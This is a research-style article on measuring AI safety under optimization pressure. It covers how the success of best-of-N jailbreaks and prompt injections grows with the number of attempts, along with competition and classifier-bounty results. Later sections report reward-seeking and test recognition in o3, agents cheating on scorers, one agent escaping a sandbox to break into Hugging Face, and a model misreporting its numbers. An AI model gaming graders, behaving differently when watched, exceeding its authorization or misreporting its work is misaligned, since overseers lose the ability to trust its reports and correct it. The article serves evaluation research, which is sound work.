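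A stricter approach, used by CaMeL and IPIGuard, is to have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out of their tests because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Showing that attacks can't succeed is better evidence of safety than a low success rate, since it doesn't depend on which attacks somebody tried. But this is possible only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance, not for those where it has to read an email to find out what to do next. Even with a fixed plan to pay an invoice, the agent has to read the amount from the invoice, and an attacker could change it. Like Nasr and colleagues, He and colleagues left these defenses out, in their case because they knew of no benchmark that would compare them fairly with defenses like RETA.

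Permission rules are a simpler way to limit an agent. Yang and colleagues tested a setting in the coding tool Claude Code that asks for confirmation before file edits and tool calls. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to 12.2% in the familiar families and 7.3% in the unfamiliar ones, but the agent's score for completing the user's task also fell, from 81% to 65% and from 84% to 72% respectively. When the researchers let a short list of common commands run without confirmation, the agent became as useful as before, but the attack success rates returned to 46.0% and 61.0%, about the same as with no guard.

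## How does the number of attempts change what a safety test means?

An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still get past a defense by trying often enough. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts on each target (for example, a forbidden request).

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

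1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Each extra attempt multiplies the target's chance of surviving by 0.99, so that chance falls exponentially.

Real targets differ in difficulty, and the share that attackers break is the average of this formula over all the targets. The table compares two sets of targets with the same average success rate on a single attempt.

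| Attempts per target | Broken if p is 5.05% for every target | Broken if p is 10% for half and 0.1% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

In the mixed set, nearly all the easy targets break within 100 attempts, while the hard ones take thousands. In an extreme case, 5% of targets always break and the others never do, so the rate stays at 5% regardless of the number of attempts.

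If there are only two groups of targets, the share that survives eventually falls exponentially again. It can keep falling slowly if the targets span a whole range of difficulties, including some that are almost impossible to break. After k attempts, the survivors are mostly targets with p below about 1/k. So if the share of targets with p below a small value x is proportional to xᵇ, the share that survives k attempts falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/kᵇ. With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the number of survivors.

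Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this pattern of near-zero probabilities is enough to produce a power law and, under mild conditions, that a power law requires it. In data from attacks on 159 harmful requests, they found that survival fell exponentially for each request, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers broke it on every request within their budget, so no nearly impossible requests slowed the fall in the average.

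### How fast does the success rate rise?

Those attacks came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent each model up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once without alterations. With altered requests, the share rose to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%, so it would have had a perfect score on a test with one plain attempt per request. The alterations contributed to the rise, because repeating the plain requests worked much less well. These models are obsolete, but the same calculation applies to newer ones.

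More attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attack methods. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random alterations with a model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker did better on the first attempt, but random alterations had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random alterations had broken 92.6% of the targets, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker.

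Researchers often compare attacks without accounting for the number of attempts each one gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one attack on the small model Vicuna beat another by 32 percentage points when the first could collect up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both could collect five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

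A judge's mistakes accumulate with attempts too. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will report at least one success on 63% of targets after 100 attempts, even if every response is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, each 100 times in its original wording. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted at least one success on all 50 requests, while an AI judge counted one on 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading every response that their judge flagged.

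### Forecasting from a small test

Testing thousands of attempts per target is expensive, so several groups have tried to forecast the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000. For text requests, their forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that attackers broke most often.

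Estimating p separately for each target and putting it into the formula is a more obvious method, but it fails for hard targets. A target with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts. If it survives, the tester would estimate p as zero and predict that the target will never break, even though 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of breaking it.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how p varies across all the targets together. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The fitted curve gives an exponent α, and the forecast for N attempts from a test with n attempts is

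survivors after N = survivors after n × (n/N)^α

If 30% of targets survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 15% should survive 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the researchers used 100 attempts per target to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method, and their largest error was about 6. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same distribution to predict how many problems a model will solve in k tries, and it divides the test budget unevenly among the problems to get more information from each sample.

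Researchers still disagree about which curve is right. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts. A five-parameter model fitted to attacks with up to 100 altered versions of each request predicted the results for 10,000 versions. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a small test will predict too many survivors in a large one, which might explain why some forecasts of attack success by Hughes and colleagues were too low. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution did not fit an attack that combined several techniques, because some targets broke on nearly every attempt and others hardly ever did.

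### Predicting the worst query

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst of many different queries is to produce a harmful answer. A query can have a small chance of producing one even if it produced none in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability, p, for each query and uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest p in a larger sample of queries.

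The researchers assume that for the top one in n queries, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n. Suppose the top one in 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the top one in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in n. The probability would then be about 0.2% for the top one in 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the top one in 100,000. In practice, they fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

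To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests some misses were very large. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while the extreme-value method did so 34% of the time.

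Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but not precise enough to certify that a model is safe.

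### What counts as one attempt?

The largest public data on attacks against AI agents come from a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Over a month, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

In this competition, about 3.4% of attempts and 12.7% of user sessions succeeded, but attackers got 100% of the models to commit every kind of violation they were aiming for. The 3.4% figure is useful for estimating how many alarms a monitoring team would see. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its bank account should care more about the 100% figure.

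The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One attack per target broke between 20% and 60% of the targets, depending on the model. Ten attacks per target broke close to 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition. The organizers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the results don't show how quickly an attacker would succeed from scratch. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 newer models and broke all of them.

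### Success rates in system cards

Some developers now report attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. For prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every target had the same 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The targets therefore probably vary a great deal in difficulty, and a forecast based only on the first figure would have been far too high for 100 attempts.

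The type of task matters as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An attacker with 200 attempts still broke the protected agent about three times as often as an attacker with one attempt broke the unprotected agent.

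Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score against known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.x. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that prompt injections succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

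If attempts are independent, an average success rate of 3.77% per attempt could mean a success rate anywhere from 3.77% to 98% after 100 attempts. It would be 3.77% if a few targets always break and the rest never do, and 98% if all targets are equally hard. Luna's lower average therefore doesn't show that it would resist a persistent attacker better than Sol.

### Constitutional Classifiers in three kinds of test

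Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers on recorded attacks, in a bounty program and in a public demonstration. In the bounty program and the demonstration, human testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject area. The bounty results in the table come from Sharma and colleagues, and the others come from a Learn Anthropic web page about the classifiers.

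| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |
| Bounty program | 183 active participants | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | 339 active participants, over 300,000 interactions | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

It took five days for anyone to get past the system in the demonstration. The automated test could not have predicted this, because it measured how often a typical prompt succeeds, while the demonstration measured whether anyone could find a strategy that works throughout.

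The bounty result looks better than the demonstration partly because the two tests were different. The bounty participants attacked a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine contained answers to more than six. Over 30 reports had an answer to the easiest question and four had one to the hardest, so the targets varied widely in difficulty here too. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader, for example with very long answers that happened to match its criteria.

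The researchers later replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts, and only 0.5% succeeded against the full system. Part of the reason is that only 16% succeeded even against a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. A developer who saw only the 0.5% might conclude that hardly anyone had obtained a forbidden answer.

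*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions by the number of serious vulnerabilities testers found in each. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Queries by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
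|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads outputs together with inputs | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

This measure takes the amount of testing into account, but the counts are small. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the production version. If that version were no better than the oldest one, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible but not certain, especially since the researchers changed the payments and questions partway through. The rates also understate the danger, because someone found that one vulnerability in 30 hours and an attacker could reuse it until Anthropic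 fixed it.

### When attackers change their method

The forecasts by Feng and colleagues are good evidence that a small test can predict the result of a much larger search, since they were off by less than two points on average after ten times as many attempts. They worked because the attacker kept drawing from the same collection of possible attacks, so each target's chance of breaking on any one attempt stayed the same.

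An attempt's chance of success changes when the attacker learns from earlier failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance. If that chance stays the same, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If it rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the attacker has a 99.5% chance. After only ten attempts, the two chances are still just 1% and 5%. Biroli therefore excludes attacks that revise earlier attempts, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt and that future queries resemble those in the test.

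An attacker can also switch to a better method. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random alterations with another published technique, they needed 274 attempts per request, instead of about 6,000, to break Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74% of requests. A forecast based on the alterations alone could have been accurate for that method and still have overestimated the number of attempts an attacker needed by a factor of more than 20.

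A long run of failed attacks has the same limitation. If 6,000 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that similar attacks succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. Willison (2026) points out that 6,000 failed prompt injections don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack will fail, and advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

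Something similar happened with the third system in the table of Constitutional Classifiers. The bounty participants made 569,000 queries and found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

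## What if the model learns what its graders want?

In the training runs described so far, policies found a scorer's flaws by trial and error. A more capable policy could also learn that it has a grader (the reward model, AI judge or program that scores its outputs) and write what it predicts will score well. This is a form of adversarial Goodhart in which the model being trained is the adversary, using what it has learned about the measure. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for such policies.

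### Habits and beliefs

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. It can be a habit that doesn't require the model to represent its grader. For example, a coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" so that they can't fail. The policies that learned to send AI judges empty answers may have worked this way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a broader tendency called reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here only means information that affects what the model does. A reward-seeking model may never cheat, because its grader may reward honest work.

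A test can reveal a habit by including the situation that triggers it. Reward-seeking is harder to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions, unless the grader's rewards conflict with those intentions. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

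A model's written reasoning reveals only some of this. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Teaching two copies of a model opposite facts

The researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research wanted to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behavior changed too. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may treat that as a test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

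They instead trained models on made-up news articles, memos and academic papers, about 4,600 for each preference they wanted to teach. Some of these documents reported that OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to code that builds lists in a compact form called a comprehension. The documents described only what the grader rewarded, never how AI models responded, so the models being trained had no behavior to imitate.

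Teaching a model about the grader alone wasn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model two conflicting preferences, such as a grader that likes comprehensions and users who prefer ordinary loops. They taught a second copy of the same model the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

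gap = R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

where R is the share of a copy's programs that use comprehensions. If the copies use them 90% and 30% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A general fondness for comprehensions raises both rates and doesn't by itself create a gap. A model that sides with users has a negative gap.

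To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean toward the grader.

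They also tried two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Averaged over conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, the gap in favor of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood had already judged that the Kimi model learned to cheat less thoroughly, so the method seems to reflect how thoroughly a model has learned to cheat.

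### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of o3, all from capabilities-focused reinforcement learning before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

The trend was clear on two of the four main tests. The increase was smaller on the other two, and for some pairs of parties the gap may not have grown. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in those settings.

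Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents' contents better. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that gives users and managers equal weight will show no gap however well it has learned what each prefers. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the increase.

Choosing between comprehensions and loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another had learned the reverse. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early checkpoint, the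 figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, had similar results.

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it may already have assumed this about the grader. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though, according to the same documents, the company's leadership didn't.

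### Why a good honesty score can mislead

Suppose a model keeps its promise with probability h if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and with probability c if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task. If it holds the first belief in a share q of cases, it keeps its promise at a rate of

q · h + (1 − q) · c

An honesty test measures this rate at the value of q in the test, which may be high because honesty tests are often recognizable. The table uses the measured rates for h and c and two invented values of q, 95% in the test and 20% in ordinary use.

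| o3 checkpoint | Promise kept, honesty rewarded (h) | Promise kept, finishing rewarded (c) | Honesty in the test | Honesty in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 60% | 75% | 63% |
| Late | 91% | 13% | 87% | 29% |

The late checkpoint would look more honest in the test but be much less honest in use. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 87% more precisely. To predict the 29%, a developer would need to know how the model behaves under each belief and how often it holds each one outside the test.

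More safety training may not solve this. If a reward-seeking model fails an honesty test, training could teach it that graders check for honesty in such situations and leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged.

### Remarks about being tested

An earlier OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), examined how often o3's reasoning included a remark that the model was probably in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On alignment tests, the share of responses with this remark rose from 2% to 20.6% during the capability training, even though OpenAI had not trained o3 on such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the remark wasn't appearing on every kind of test.

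Metagaming is the post's broader term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. It increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

Recognizing a test didn't reliably make the model behave better. In a test about seeking power, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model often identified an alignment test correctly and still chose the misaligned action. One possible reason is that it guessed wrong about what the test rewarded. A model can know it is in an alignment test and still conclude that graders want it to follow instructions whatever the consequences. A reward-seeking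 model that guesses badly will therefore score poorly, and its score could rise simply because it learns to guess better.

By the time o3 was released, OpenAI's later training had reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses in a test with an impossible coding task. In a test where scoring too well would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

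The most encouraging result came from a test about falsifying logs, where misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. Training a model against a monitor that looks for such reasoning can teach it to avoid detection.

Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses, although these counts include only reasoning that the models wrote out.

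### Do the newest models cheat less?

The o3 results come from an old model before its safety training, and newer models do much better on several tests of cheating. In December 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Ukrainian report on the same results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so small differences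 among the lowest rates mean little.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In July 2026, some of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorized to do. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Those tasks are probably harder to recognize as a test, so the smaller improvement is more informative.

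Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra and found little misbehavior. But Transformer reports that Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra so often recognized that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

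Anthropic's models show the same trend. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, during an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behavior changed as a result. If awareness made the model behave better, the audit overstates how well it behaves elsewhere, by an amount that the 43% figure doesn't measure.

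In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of a task that tempts a model to take a shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task. The added line may also have made it clearer that shortcuts were unwelcome, but that would probably have affected Fable 5.1 too.

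The difference between the two versions bears on an objection to the idea that models seek reward. *models may behave differently in graded episodes* separates flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes instilled by past rewards, and argues that current models' known problems look like reflexes because they persist even when the context removes the reason for them. Fable 5.1 fits that description here, but Fable 5.2 and the late o3 checkpoint don't. The o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader.

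The rates also vary a lot between tests. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had found no difference between them. When peralice first skimmed the transcripts an automatic grader had flagged, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On a closer read, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

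The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lack of candor in five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That was in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Cheating or misunderstanding?

A model that has learned to pass well-known tests may still fail slightly altered versions of them. Dean Valentine found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable still cheat on simple variants of alignment tests. In one variant, the prompt says the test measures "your ability to play chess" against a strong program, and only a win earns points. The model's environment contains Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human.

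In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated the chess test with Astra. The model used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the file in each of five new games, never used the engine and lost all five.

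Hoang concludes that the original prompt was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so "your ability" could reasonably have included them. Hoang tried 41 other wordings, three times each, and gave the five most promising ten fresh games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was enough to reduce engine use to one game in ten. These samples are small, and even if Astra still used the engine 45% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in five games out of five. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be luck.

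The result also counts against the idea that Astra values the stated score above everything else, because Astra gave up every point once the rule was clear. However, a model that tries to guess what its grader wants might do the same if it took the definition as a sign that the grader would check for engine use.

Even if Astra misunderstood the first prompt, that is a problem for anyone who relies on the model. Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, notes that an experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, while a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what they intended.

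## What would an evaluation under optimization have to measure?

Before relying on a scorer, a developer can run some of the optimization against it and measure the results with something other than that scorer. The test can't cover every output that training might produce or every attack that somebody might invent, and how much it reveals depends on how the developer sets it up.

### What the test has to specify

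A result under optimization means little without a description of the optimizer, the information it had and how long it ran. When the PIGuard filter protected an agent, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 71% of scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark that writes new prompt injections for each defense, succeeded against the same filter in 4.6% of cases. That search had six rounds of revision against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each injection had to work for several different user requests.

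Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see its outputs and their probabilities, and those who see only its outputs. They set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all. They don't consider a defense secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day. A developer comparing two versions of a filter may still prefer a fixed compute budget, which takes less computing power and is easier to repeat, but the result won't apply to attackers with more resources.

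The test also has to measure results at several levels of optimization pressure. For example, the two hypothetical reward models in an earlier table performed equally well in best-of-2 sampling but very differently in best-of-1,000.

Success has to be measured in a way that the optimizer cannot influence or learn from. In the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, the reward model Robometer received only camera images, while the researchers used the simulator's internal state to determine which drawer had moved. In one set of experiments, Robometer's success detector classified 89% of wrong-drawer attempts as successes, compared with 73% of real successes. If the researchers had relied on it to count successes, they would have missed the problem.

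Developers should test the policy and scorer they plan to use together. A reward model that works well with one policy may work badly with another. For example, the same Tulu reward model was the best of four for one version of Llama and the worst for another.

The outputs people inspect should include the highest-scoring ones. Suppose again that one output in 1,000 has a flaw, and that the reward model scores outputs with this flaw above all others. A random sample of 500 outputs has a 39% chance of containing the flaw. But if the developer generates 500,000 outputs and reads the 500 with the highest scores, nearly all of them will have it.

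Finally, the developer should decide in advance when to stop. Otherwise it's tempting to report the best checkpoint of a training run, or to end an attack once it has failed for long enough. Aouad and colleagues suggest a KL divergence budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. This is a useful rough guide, but a developer still has to measure where quality peaks. For 100,000 comparisons, their formulas give budgets from 1.5 to 12.2 nats, depending on whether 1% or 100% of answers suit a given prompt and on whether one uses the lower or upper bound.

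### A protocol for a reward model

A developer who wants to train a policy against a new reward model can start with the sampling scheme that Aouad and colleagues used, which draws 8,192 answers from the starting policy for each of 128 prompts. The reward model gives every answer a proxy score, and an independent reference gives it a second score.

These answers are enough to estimate the result of best-of-n for every n up to 8,192. For each prompt, rank the answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let g(i) be the reference score of the answer in position i. The expected reference score under best-of-n is

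sum over i from n to 8,192 of g(i) · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(8,192, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The answer in position i wins a draw of n answers only if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it, and the fraction is the probability of that. Averaging over the prompts gives one point on the curve for each n. The curve runs from 0 to 8.0 nats.

The developer then looks for the n at which the reference score peaks, which is easy if the peak comes early. With the weaker of the two hypothetical reward models, the gain peaks at 0.63 when n = 9 and falls to 0.36 by n = 100. With the better one, the gain peaks at 1.00 near n = 150 and is still 0.83 at n = 8,192. This drop is harder to detect because each prompt contributes only one answer at n = 8,192. If the reference scores of those answers have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 128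 prompts has a standard error of 0.09, about half the size of the drop.

Choosing the highest point of a noisy curve also exaggerates that point's height, so the developer should find the peak with half the prompts and measure its height with the other half.

The developer next does a short training run with the algorithm they intend to use, measuring the proxy and reference scores on new prompts at each of perhaps ten checkpoints. They should compare training with best-of-n at equal proxy scores, not equal KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that the two methods' curves were fairly similar when plotted that way. If best-of-n peaked at a proxy gain of 2 points but the trained policy's reference score is already falling at 1 point, training has exposed a problem that best-of-n did not. If the two curves roughly agree, the developer can continue training to a proxy gain of about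 2 points. Stopping there may be overcautious, since reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### What existing samples can't show about training

Selection can only find behavior that the starting policy already produces. The protocol draws about a million answers, so a behavior that occurs less than once in 350,000 answers has at least a 5% chance of never appearing. This sample is large enough to detect some flaws. For example, at the rate Lyu and colleagues measured, it would contain more than 100 empty or evasive answers.

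Training can also create new behavior by combining or extending what the policy already does, so Luo and colleagues describe reweighting existing samples as only a first approximation to full training. For example, the starting policy that Liu and colleagues used had probably never praised its own refusals. The trained policies learned this trick so late in training that a short run would have missed it too.

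Best-of-n selection also doesn't show how quickly a policy will learn, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. To catch problems that develop during training, the developer has to sample again periodically from the current policy, so that the samples reflect what the policy has learned since the last round.

### Predicting which failures robot training will amplify

Luo and colleagues used the tilt formula, which gives the best policy for a reward with a KL penalty, to design a test that needs no training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a known kind of failure or some other failure, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If the known failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make that failure more common. The test used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for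 a single training run.

In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. The test therefore predicted that wrong-drawer attempts would become more common, even though successes scored slightly higher, at 0.64. This test compares the score of a particular failure with the policy's average across all its attempts, rather than checking whether successes outscore failures, as an ordinary accuracy test does.

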